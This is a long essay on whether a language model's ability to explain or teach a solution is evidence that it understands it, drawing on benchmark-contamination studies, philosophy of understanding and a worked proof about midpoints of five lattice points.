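# Whether a language model's ability to teach a solution is evidence that it understands it

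## The question and one solution to test it on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, one small piece at a time, in reply to text a user gives it. Such programs now solve problems in mathematics and programming that very few people can solve. But a correct solution doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have worked the problem out, or it may have relied on answer-matching, which here means producing the right answer from stored text or surface cues, without whatever would carry over to a changed problem. The written solution looks the same either way, but the difference matters when someone relies on the model for a problem slightly different from those it has encountered.

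One proposed remedy, borrowed from the classroom, is to have the model explain or teach its solution and to grade the result. In an explanation test, a human or machine judge grades the explanation. In a teaching test, the model teaches a learner, and the grade depends on what the learner can then do. The learner may be another language model, called a student model, which is usually weaker. Both tests are meant to determine whether the model understands the solution, which a right answer does not settle. To understand a solution is, roughly, to grasp why it works, well enough to say what would change if the problem changed, though philosophers have rival accounts of understanding.

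### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In Harvard University's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains that such a network starts with random weights, uses them to calculate results from data, and learns by adjusting them when the results are wrong.

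The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, on a check that the answer is right. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

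Pre-training favours the right continuation and the check favours the right answer, whether or not the network reached it through understanding. Training can therefore produce a general method or remembered answers, and probably produces some of both. A general method will often earn more reward because it covers problems that the remembered answers do not. A developer cannot simply look up the source of a given answer, since training leaves a vast set of weights and no index of documents.

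Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a set way of marking the answers. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, and tests it cannot see check whether the change works. A score is good evidence of ability only if the questions were not in the model's training data. When they were, researchers call this contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to sharing an exam's problems and solutions with students beforehand. Those students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

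OpenAI had GPT-5 question three then-recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned the corrected line of code and its place in the file. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's chain of thought mentions roughly which release of the software introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30 per cent of the successor's tasks are broken.

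*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test questions get into training data. Developers scrape the benchmark's own files from the web. They also scrape blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions that keep the structure of a problem. Question-and-answer sets for post-training contain items much like the benchmark's, and some developers include benchmark items on purpose to raise their scores. The second route matters most for a teaching test, because teaching materials contain explanations as well as answers. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new benchmarks to repositories, forums and derived datasets so quickly that developers can hardly keep them out of the training data.

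Filtering out exact copies does not solve the problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that share the core of a test question but word it differently. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter removed 6.5 per cent of these reworded duplicates. Training on such duplicates raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on other questions from the same benchmark, but mostly did not raise it on related benchmarks. (On one related benchmark, Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent, where guessing gives about 24, so the test might have been too hard to show a modest gain.) A model can therefore match answers without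 recalling them word for word, by learning something that helps with other questions from the same benchmark but not with related benchmarks.

A score may even rank two systems in the wrong order. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignores air friction, and gets 76 per cent. But LOOK-UP cannot answer for a time that is not in its table. A real case is partly similar. Keyon Vafa, also quoted in the Harvard University article, and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. Its directions were accurate 99 per cent of the time, but the map the researchers rebuilt from them contained invented roads and jumps across Central Park.

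None of this shows that models only match. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes the hypothesis as one of the biggest open problems in mathematics until AI solved it, and a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has published. The same case shows that a solution can be correct before anyone has begun to teach it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof as millions of lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no paper to explain it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expects the way from there to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

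### The oral examination

The idea of questioning a machine about its own work goes back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing pointed out that examiners use a viva voce, an oral examination, to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an interrogator questions a witness about a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it would not scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and would not be an insulting comparison, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one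 like Christmas.

Each question changes something in the line, or in the reason just given for it, and asks what follows, so a memorised commentary on the original helps less with every step. Turing was answering the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not grant that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing claimed that Jefferson could hardly dismiss answers so "satisfactory and sustained" as "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover tricks like playing back a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He did not claim that a viva would detect feeling. A present-day model has had a library of classroom notes on Shakespeare to draw on, which Turing's imaginary witness did not.

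Teaching tests extend the viva by replacing the examiner with a learner. *Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs a deeper understanding of the material to teach it effectively, and that memorised answers become ineffective. A small student model first answers a multiple-choice question. The model under test, which cannot see the options, judges that answer and offers guidance, and the student tries the question again, for three rounds. The teacher's score is the student gain, which is the student's score after teaching minus its score before. *TeachBench* (2026) likewise compares a student model's answers with and without teaching.

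### Five points in the plane

The dispute is easier to follow with one small solution as an example. The problem is to show that, among any five different points in the plane with whole-number coordinates, at least two have a midpoint whose coordinates are also whole numbers.

The proof starts with the midpoint of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), which is ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (y₁ + y₂)/2). The sum of two whole numbers is even, and so half of it is whole, exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd. The midpoint therefore has whole-number coordinates exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both even or both odd, and the same is true of y₁ and y₂. Every point belongs to one of four classes: even-even, even-odd, odd-even or odd-odd. Among five points, at least two must share a class (mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle), and the midpoint of those two has whole-number coordinates. Bogomolny notes in *Five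 Lattice Points* that four points would not be enough. For example, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are all in different classes, so no two of them have a midpoint with whole-number coordinates.

Futility Closet's *Lattice Work* (2012) prints the problem with its full solution, and the University of Washington's *Math Circle* set it as homework. The proof is very probably in the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web, so the problem is a fair example of the difficulty.

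A model asked how many points guarantee such a pair could answer "five" by guessing. It could recite the proof just from having seen it before. To explain the proof, it has to say why the classes depend on whether coordinates are even or odd, why four points can fail, and which step would change if the points lay in space. (Three coordinates give eight classes, so nine points are needed.) Someone who understands why evenness matters in the proof can also solve a variant that asks for a whole point one third of the way from one marked point to another. The first coordinate of that point is (2x₁ + x₂)/3, which is whole exactly when x₁ and x₂ leave the same remainder on division by three. Each coordinate has three possible remainders, which gives nine classes, so ten points are needed. A question like this, which needs the taught idea but differs from the problem that was taught, is called a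 transfer item.

Teaching involves a learner who already believes something. A learner might hear "four classes" and take them to be the four quadrants of the plane. The mistake is natural because there are four quadrants, a pair of positive-or-negative labels picks out each one, and of five points off the axes two must share one. The learner can therefore follow the whole argument and feel that it is complete. Repeating the proof may well leave the confusion in place, and two pairs of points would work better. The points (1, 1) and (2, 3) share a quadrant, but their midpoint is (1.5, 2). The points (3, 5) and (−1, −3) lie in opposite quadrants, and their midpoint is (1, 1). Sharing a quadrant is neither sufficient nor necessary for the midpoint to have integer coordinates, and the teacher can ask what the second pair has in common that the first lacks. To construct these pairs from scratch,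 a teacher has to infer what the learner believes from what the learner says and find where that belief differs from the proof.

### Two forms of the argument

Suppose that a model does all this, and that the learner afterwards solves the version in space unaided. The strong form of the argument from teaching then runs as follows:

1. Only what understands a solution can teach it.
2. This model teaches the midpoint solution.
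3. Therefore, this model understands the midpoint solution.

The argument is valid, so any flaw must be in its premises. The first premise, that nothing could teach a learner a solution without understanding it, is a very strong claim. One clear counterexample would refute it.

The weak form of the claim is only that good teaching makes it more probable that the model understands. A single case of good teaching without understanding does not refute it. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such teaching is from a model that understands than from one that does not. Good teaching might raise the probability of understanding above what it was before any test, or above what it was once the model had given the right answer. The argument that teaching is a better test than answering requires the second, since otherwise the lesson adds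 no evidence beyond the answer.

The weak form is the one worth taking seriously. Experiments can support or undermine it, and it can hold to different degrees for different models, solutions and learners. A lesson that clears up the quadrant confusion might be substantial evidence of understanding, but a lesson might be very little evidence if the learner only needed reminding of the proof.

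## What it is to understand a solution

A person can know the five-point proof in three different ways. One person knows that it is correct because a teacher or a proof checker vouches for it. Another has gone through it line by line and knows why each step follows from the last. A third sees the idea that makes it work, which is that it only matters whether each coordinate is even or odd, and there are fewer combinations of even and odd than there are points.

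The first way falls short of understanding. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean has checked the proof made with Claude may have no idea why that proof works. The second way comes closer, but a careful reader can agree that two odd numbers have an even sum, that every point falls into one of four classes, and that two of any five points must share a class, and still see the classes as an arbitrary trick. Such a reader cannot say why the proof sorts points by whether their coordinates are even or odd and not, for example, by quadrant. It does so because the midpoint formula divides by two, and seeing this requires connecting the first step of the proof with a later one.

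The philosopher Stephen Grimm illustrates a similar gap with a sum in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. Someone who learns from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth. If a reliable friend adds that the answer is necessarily 293, the person knows that too, but still does not see that it could not be otherwise. Being told more truths of this kind would not help. Philosophers usually call what is missing "grasp", but they disagree about what it is.

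### Knowing what depends on what

It seems possible to know what caused an event without understanding why it happened, which conflicts with a view going back to Aristotle that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. Grimm's paper retells a case from Duncan Pritchard in which a child's house burns down and the fire chief tells the child that faulty wiring was responsible. The child now knows the cause, but Pritchard denies that the child understands why the house burned down, because the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills has a parallel case about reasons. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering of animals on modern farms, and that someone learns this from a reliable authority. That person may still have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions.

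Grimm defends the old view by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. The child might simply accept the chief's sentence and be ready to repeat it to friends, or might see how the fire depended on the wiring and that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm counts the second as understanding, though less of it than the fire chief has. Similarly, a cook knows that the onions are making their eyes water, while a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would sting and that an onion bred without them would not. Grimm argues that if understanding required the chemistry, it might as well require the underlying physics, and then hardly anyone would understand anything.

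Questions about changed cases are a natural way to measure this kind of knowledge. Woodward (1997) holds that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under other conditions. Such an explanation lets someone answer what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions.

Causes are an awkward fit for mathematics, since nothing makes a theorem come true at a particular time. Grimm therefore widens "cause" to cover any kind of dependence, such as the dependence of Xanthippe's widowhood on Socrates' death. In this sense, the number five in the midpoint problem depends on the number of classes, which depends on how many coordinates a point has and on the number the formula divides by. Someone who grasps these dependences can say what would happen if the number of coordinates or the divisor changed. If we define understanding a solution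 as a grasp of why it works that is good enough to say what would change if the problem changed, we roughly follow Grimm and use Woodward's questions as the measure.

*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) also begins from explanation, and holds that to understand why a phenomenon occurs is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Strevens imagines a biology student learning about "effective population", a number that biologists use in place of the actual population to make a simplified model more accurate. The student learns the formulas and the conditions for using each by rote, and gets every straightforward exercise right. The student knows the correct explanation and may even have memorised the definition, but has no idea why the model needs a number other than the actual population.

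This student's lack of understanding is harder to detect than that of the child in Pritchard's case, because the student can solve new problems as long as they are of a familiar kind. The student is therefore a better comparison for a language model trained on many versions of a problem.

Strevens lists Kareem Khalifa among the philosophers who treat grasp as a kind of knowledge, and Hills and Daniel Wilkenfeld among those who treat it as a set of abilities. The distinction is not sharp, since abilities often rest on knowledge. Strevens himself proposes that grasping a property is a single ability, the ability to recognise instances of it. In the midpoint proof the relevant property is belonging to the same class, and the learner who mistook the classes for quadrants fails to recognise it. That learner can recite that there are four classes but would put (3, 5) and (−1, −3) into different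 ones, although all four coordinates are odd.

### Abilities and compact representations

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out the six abilities that make up Hills's own account. They concern a conclusion, the reason for it, and a similar conclusion with a similar reason. Each ability has a counterpart in the midpoint problem.

| Ability on Hills's list | In the midpoint problem |
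|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | Follow the argument from even and odd coordinates when a teacher gives it |
| Explain in one's own words | Give the argument without a textbook's wording |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | From "five points, four classes", conclude that some pair has a whole midpoint |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | From "nine points, eight classes", conclude the same for points in space |
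| Give the reason, given the conclusion | Told that five points are always enough, supply the four classes |
| Give a similar reason, given a similar conclusion | Told that ten points are enough for the one-third version, supply the nine classes |

Hills treats all six as necessary, but allows that people have them to different degrees and that some cases may call for further abilities. The fourth and sixth matter most for separating understanding from recital, because the others concern only the original problem and a well-read reciter could at least appear to have them. The sixth also has a practical advantage, because when the question already contains the number ten, no one can earn credit by guessing it and the whole mark depends on the reason.

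Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, argues that understanding a subject means having a mental representation of it that one can alter in useful ways, for example to correct a small mistake or to judge a similar case. How much a person must be able to do depends on the context. A student may count as understanding a topic in an introductory history class but not among experts.

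Christoph Kelp objects with the case of an entirely passive agent that knows every truth, including which truths follow from which, but never draws an inference. Kelp thinks this agent understands everything. If it does, understanding cannot require manipulating representations. A defender of Wilkenfeld can answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that knowing every truth does not amount to understanding every truth. Each side more or less assumes what the other denies. Pritchard's case of the child gives the defender some support, since the child also has the knowledge but seems to lack something else.

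*Understanding as Compression*, a later paper by Wilkenfeld, offers a more exact version of the idea. Wilkenfeld observes that logic students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that their teacher has not memorised but can rebuild from a few basic facts and rules. He proposes that understanding consists in having a small, accurate "kernel" of information and the ability to generate the rest from it. By contrast, a fellow student of his memorised an entire proof to write it out quickly in an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial step.

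Wilkenfeld borrows a measure of compression from statistics, the minimum description length. It adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. By this measure, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. For example, a string that alternates between 0 and 1 for a million places can be described by a short rule and its first digit.

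The midpoint proof compresses well by this standard. For two points with whole-number coordinates, the point 1/k of the way from the first to the second also has whole-number coordinates exactly when the two points' matching coordinates leave the same remainder on division by k. With d coordinates there are kᵈ classes of remainders, so the smallest number of points that guarantees such a pair is kᵈ + 1. This formula gives 5 for midpoints in the plane, 9 for midpoints in space and 10 for thirds in the plane. It also gives 28 for thirds in space, a case a student may never have met, whereas a reciter needs a separate text for each case.

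The rule about remainders is also deeper than the rule about even and odd, in a sense that Chen and colleagues trace to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A model with Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. Likewise, the rule about even and odd follows from the remainder rule when k equals 2.

Wilkenfeld considers the objection that some compression brings no understanding. Someone might remember a quick rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and learn the rest by rote. He replies that his account concerns persons, who could hardly ever store a proof by the patterns in its symbols, although a computer might do so perfectly well. This reply may be good enough for students, but it fails where the objection is strongest, because a language model might well compress a proof in ways that no person would.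 For a model, the account needs a further condition on what the kernel contains. The obvious condition is that it contain what the result depends on, which brings the account back towards Grimm's.

### What a score can settle

Chen and colleagues sort accounts like these into two families. On an ability-based account, a system's understanding consists in what it can do. On a model-based account, it consists in what the system has inside it, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another. ("Model" here means an internal picture of a subject, not a language model.) Good test performance may therefore constitute understanding on an ability-based account, but on a model-based account it can only be evidence of what the system has inside it.

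Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists comparing the two programs that predict how far an object falls. The scientists accept the scores, 83 per cent for LOOK-UP and 76 per cent for EQUATION, but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding. Marking the same test again would not settle the disagreement. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as only indirect evidence and prefers EQUATION because its formula, d = ½gt², captures how the distance d depends on the time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

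A different test might rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP. If the table has entries only for whole numbers of seconds, LOOK-UP cannot answer how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, but EQUATION computes ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres. If the original test had 100 questions, adding ten about times missing from the table would lower LOOK-UP's score to 83 out of 110, or 75.5 per cent, and EQUATION would overtake it if it still got 76 per cent right. The original ranking therefore depended a good deal on how many of the test's questions were in the table. An ability-based account can be consistent with Dr Decode's view of the two programs if the ability it requires extends to new cases.

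A system might have an internal representation that it doesn't use, which is a problem for accounts that base understanding on representations. Few people would say that someone who regularly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if researchers found the law encoded in that person's brain. Ability-based accounts have difficulties too, because no finite set of answers settles which ability a system has. EQUATION's success in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Looking inside the system is one way to decide how far to generalise, so in practice researchers who favour either kind of account may want both behavioural and internal evidence.

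EQUATION also lacks a physicist's knowledge that the formula ignores the air. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that a scientist who mistook the ideal gas law, a deliberate simplification, for a literal fact would have a defective understanding of how gases behave. By that standard, EQUATION understands falling objects better than LOOK-UP but worse than a competent student, who can say which objects the formula will get wrong.

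The contrast draws on two older thought experiments. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Searle claimed that the person would seem to understand Chinese but would not. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each input in a giant database of possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. LOOK-UP resembles Block's machine more closely than Searle's room. But Searle's argument also applies to EQUATION, because a book of instructions can contain a formula. If the argument works, EQUATION understands no more than LOOK-UP does.

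Language models are not machines of Block's kind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) points out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but also produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more careful sceptic says that they interpolate, succeeding on problems close enough to their training examples and failing on problems further away. Strevens's biology student is limited in much the same way.

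Chen and colleagues add two requirements that a philosopher may attach to either family. The first is that understanding depends on having the right history. Suppose that an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and that a second Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says that it understands only the first Alex is treating its history as part of understanding. This requirement is probably easier to meet for mathematics than for people or strawberries. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) suggests that code and examples can give a computer a whole algorithm, whereas text cannot give it a strawberry. The second requirement is that understanding should involve some conscious experience. This may have merit for understanding grief or love, but the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to understanding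 even in people, as the learner with the quadrants shows.

### Changing the problem

A reciter could store the published five-point proof, with the remarks that usually accompany it, and reword all of it fluently. It would not fully understand the solution under any of the accounts so far, but not every changed question would reveal that.

Whether four points would be enough is a question of Woodward's kind, since it is about what follows when a condition changes. But the counterexample, the corners of a unit square, is often printed beside the proof, so the reciter may have stored it too. Moving the points into space is a somewhat better test. A reciter that has only the text for the plane will fail it, but the version with nine points in space is also a familiar exercise. And someone who has seen that the answer is five in the plane and nine in space could guess 17 for four dimensions by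 continuing the pattern.

Replacing "half" with "a third" in the stored proof and leaving the rest alone does not prove the one-third version. The altered proof claims that any two points with only odd coordinates have a whole point one third of the way between them, but the point one third of the way from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is (5/3, 5/3). It also still gives the answer five, when even nine points can fail. The nine points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2 all lie in different classes. To get to ten, the reciter would have to replace even and odd with remainders on division by three. The old proof doesn't include that step, so the reciter would have to see why it used even and odd.

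A change to the problem can also leave nearly all of its wording in place. Suppose every point must lie on the line where the two coordinates are equal, and we want the smallest number of points that guarantees that some pair has a midpoint with whole-number coordinates. The problem is still about whole-number points in the plane and their midpoints, so anything that responds to those cues will answer five. But each point on this line has coordinates that are both even or both odd, which leaves only two classes, so three points are enough.

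Accounts of understanding differ on why the reciter fails. For Grimm, it does not see that the number of classes depends on the divisor and on which points the problem allows. Strevens would check whether it can tell which points share a remainder, and would find that it still sorts them by evenness. On Wilkenfeld's account, its stored text is not a kernel that it can alter and expand. On a model-based account, it gives the wrong answer because it lacks a representation of remainders that helps produce the answer.

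A correct answer to a changed problem is less conclusive than the reciter's wrong answer, because a model can get the right number without understanding the solution. A model that can run programs could search a small grid, find many sets of nine points without a suitable pair, never find such a set of ten, and report the number ten. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying which system a claim of understanding is about, which matters here because the system could be the model alone or the model with a computer to run its programs. Either way, the search shows that the number is ten but doesn't explain why. A follow-up question that gives the number and asks for the reason would distinguish knowing the answer from understanding why it is correct.

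A change to the problem may also make it too hard to test understanding of the original solution. One such change is to ask how many points guarantee three whose centre of gravity has whole coordinates. Three points in the same class modulo 3 always do, and there are nine classes, so 19 points are enough to put three in one class. But three points in different classes can also work, as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) do, and the true answer is nine, which takes a new idea to prove. Someone who answered 19 would have understood the midpoint solution perfectly well, so failure on this question is poor evidence against understanding it.

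### A graded scale

Reid and Vempala built a scale for understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, on Wilkenfeld's idea of a representation that one can manipulate. One of their two examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15 the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3. The scale has five levels:

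1. Get the right answer for a simple case, such as 24 and 15.
2. Show every step for a longer case, such as 462 and 948.
3. Write a program that works for any two whole numbers.
4. Find an example with a given property, or explain the method to a given audience. One task asks which number below 55 makes the method take the most steps when paired with 55. (It is 34.) Another asks for an explanation for a student who struggles with division with remainders.
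5. Reason about changed inputs or a changed algorithm. One task asks whether doubling the larger number always means more divisions. It does not, since 3 and 2 take two divisions while 6 and 2 take one.

Reid and Vempala note that a fixed script could reach the first three levels. Explaining is at the fourth level, below answering questions about changes. On a similar scale for the midpoint problem, finding four points that fail would be at the fourth level, and the one-third version would be at the fifth.

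Reid and Vempala checked the scale on students from university algorithms courses. Each student answered five questions, one for each level, about either Euclid's method or the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the greatest flow a network can carry. Explanations earned marks for being correct, suiting their audience and conveying intuition. Of the 34 students, they excluded those who said they did not understand the algorithm or who completed less than half of the questions, leaving 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Average scores fell from each level to the next. The doctoral students scored higher than the undergraduates on the fourth and fifth levels, but there was no statistically significant difference on the first three.

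The fall in scores is weak support, because scores will fall on any exam whose questions get harder. The gap between the two groups is better evidence, because it appears where further training should matter most. Still, 23 students is a very small sample, and it left out those who said they did not understand, who could have provided the clearest test of the scale.

Reid and Vempala gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long superseded. The models did better at writing code than at working through a case, and the students did the reverse, so the order of the levels reflects what is hard for people. Within the fourth level, the models were better at explaining Ford–Fulkerson than at finding examples. When asked for a network on which the algorithm sends exactly six separate flows before it stops, six of nine students described six parallel routes, and the other three did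 not try. None of the models' networks needed six flows. A current model would very likely manage this, but the older models show that a system can explain a method fluently without being able to produce a simple example of it at work.

### Part of understanding or a sign of it

On Hills's account, being able to explain a solution in one's own words is part of understanding it, so an explanation test examines part of understanding directly. But a single explanation is only a sample of that ability, and a recited one is not a sample of it at all, because the words are someone else's. Even a perfect explanation leaves the other abilities on Hills's list untested, including the two that concern changed cases.

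Hills's list does not include teaching. Reid and Vempala come closer to it when they require an explanation to suit its audience. To clear up the confusion about quadrants, a teacher has to follow the learner's reasoning, which resembles the first ability on Hills's list, and work out what the learner believes. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the teacher has two targets of understanding, the solution and the learner. A lesson can fail because the teacher misunderstands either one, so a low student gain is not by itself evidence that the teacher misunderstands the mathematics.

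On a model-based account, explaining and teaching are both only signs of understanding. An explanation is a weaker sign when the model could easily have produced the same words without understanding, as it could for a proof as widely published as this one. Evidence from inside the network, such as a representation of remainders that the model uses, would be more direct. On either kind of account, a fresh explanation of why the one-third version needs ten points is better evidence than an explanation of the original, because it exercises the sixth ability on Hills's list and would be hard to produce without some representation of the remainders.

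## Whether explaining or teaching requires understanding

The idea that only someone who understands a thing can teach it goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote in *Metaphysics* that the ability to teach is a sign that a person knows. He was comparing people who have an art, such as medicine, with people who have only experience. A healer with only experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others, while one who has the art also knows why it helped. Aristotle concludes that "artists can teach, and men of mere experience cannot".

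The first remark supports only the weak form of the argument from teaching, that good teaching makes understanding more probable, because a sign can mislead. The second remark comes close to the premise of the strong form, and it is doubtful even for medicine. A nurse who doesn't know why a poultice works can still teach an apprentice how to make one and when to apply it. The apprentice then knows as much about it as the nurse, but neither knows why it works. A defender of the premise should therefore restrict it to teaching someone why a solution works, and exclude teaching someone only to carry it out or repeat it.

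### When an explanation is proper

Turri, in *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, proposes that people who explain something ought to understand it. The evidence is mostly about how people talk. "Do you understand why the fire started?" works as a request for an explanation, although it literally asks only about the listener. "Sorry, I don't understand it myself" is a good excuse for not giving one. Someone who offers an explanation can be challenged with "But you don't understand why it happened". It also sounds absurd to offer an explanation of an event while admitting that you don't understand it. Turri suggests that people who offer to explain represent themselves as understanding, which would account for all these patterns.

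Turri also derives the norm from three premises: people should assert only what they know, an explanation consists of assertions that answer a question such as "why?", and to understand is to know the answer. The third premise makes understanding fairly easy to attain. On Turri's account, someone who says that a short circuit caused the fire expresses understanding by expressing knowledge that it did. But the child in Pritchard's example, who has the fire chief's word about the faulty wiring, also has this kind of knowledge. So even if explaining required understanding in Turri's sense, an explanation would not show that the speaker grasps why something happened, which is what the child lacks.

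In *Telling, Showing and Knowing*, Buckwalter and Turri make a parallel claim about skills: people should show others how to do something only if they know how to do it themselves. If an eight-year-old tells younger children that today they will learn to tie a shoelace, the younger children can sensibly reply, "You know how to tie shoelaces?" It would be odd for the eight-year-old to say, "I don't know how to do this, but watch me: this is how it's done."

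In *Helping Others to Understand*, Gaszczyk (2023) argues that an explanation is proper only if it puts the audience in a position to understand. Gaszczyk illustrates this with a series of videos in which an expert explains one subject at five levels, from a child up to a fellow expert. The midpoint proof could also be explained at different levels. A child could colour the points of a grid with four colours in a repeating two-by-two pattern and discover that two points of the same colour always have a grid point halfway between them. For a mathematician, "parity, then pigeonhole" would be enough. Gaszczyk even counts some false explanations as proper, such as a primary-school lesson in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets, because it gives the pupils some understanding of the atom. Under this norm, we can infer less about the speaker from a proper explanation, because what makes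 it proper is what the audience can get from it.

None of these norms can support the strong argument, because they concern when an explanation is proper, and the argument's premise concerns when one is possible. Gaszczyk cites Timothy Williamson's observation that someone who breaks a rule of a game is still playing it. Similarly, people who explain what they do not understand may be doing something wrong, but they are still explaining. The existence of such a norm counts against the premise. Habgood-Coote points out about showing, in *Knowing-How, Showing, and Epistemic Norms*, that a norm is genuine only if people can perform the action without meeting it. A genuine norm against explaining without understanding therefore implies that people can do it. Turri also leaves open whether the norm is a strict requirement or only a strong tendency with exceptions.

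A norm could still support the weak form. If most people follow it, perhaps because others challenge those who don't, then a person's explanation is some evidence that the person understands. But this depends on how often speakers break the norm and what consequences they face when they do. These facts about a particular population of speakers can't be inferred from the norm itself, and what holds for people may not hold for language models.

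### Who supplies the understanding

Philosophers and historians have offered several possible counterexamples to the premise, but in some of them the teacher lacks something other than understanding.

Habgood-Coote's cases are about skills. Carmine Caruso, one of the most celebrated brass teachers of the twentieth century, played the saxophone, violin and piano but no brass instrument. His student Julie Landsman recalled going to musical conventions to demonstrate exercises that he could not play. In an invented case, a trampoline coach, Janine, has a very high success rate at teaching the double back somersault. She is strong enough to do one but has been too busy teaching to learn how. Another coach, Laura, draws a diagram showing a diver how to combine somersaults and twists into a dive, although an injury ended her own career before she had learned the back somersault.

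These teachers are a serious problem for Buckwalter and Turri. Habgood-Coote argues that Janine's lessons are not improper, and that it would not be absurd for her to offer to teach the move while admitting that she does not know how to do it. The oddity that Buckwalter and Turri noticed arises only when the teacher is about to demonstrate.

These cases are much less of a problem for the premise about understanding. Janine can tell a good somersault from a bad one, and she plausibly knows how the move is done and how people learn it. She lacks the practical knowledge that comes from practice, but she can teach from her understanding while her students do the practice themselves. Similarly, Laura understands how the parts of the dive fit together, and her diver can already perform them. The cases do show that the ability to teach something can be separate from the ability to do it. By analogy,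 a model might be good at teaching the midpoint proof and bad at finding proofs of that kind, or the reverse.

Habgood-Coote also mentions parents who help their children learn the violin by the Suzuki method without being able to play themselves. The violin teacher teaches the parent how to teach the child. A parent could presumably follow the teacher's instructions faithfully with little idea of what an exercise is for, and then the teacher would have most of the understanding.

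Teachers can also explain a theory they do not believe. *Norms of Assertion* (Lackey 2007) defends the view that people can properly assert things they do not know. Lackey's example is Stella, a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she thinks she has a duty to. Gaszczyk changes the example so that Stella teaches at a university and is an expert on the theory. In this version, her students come to understand evolution over a semester, although she believes it never happened.

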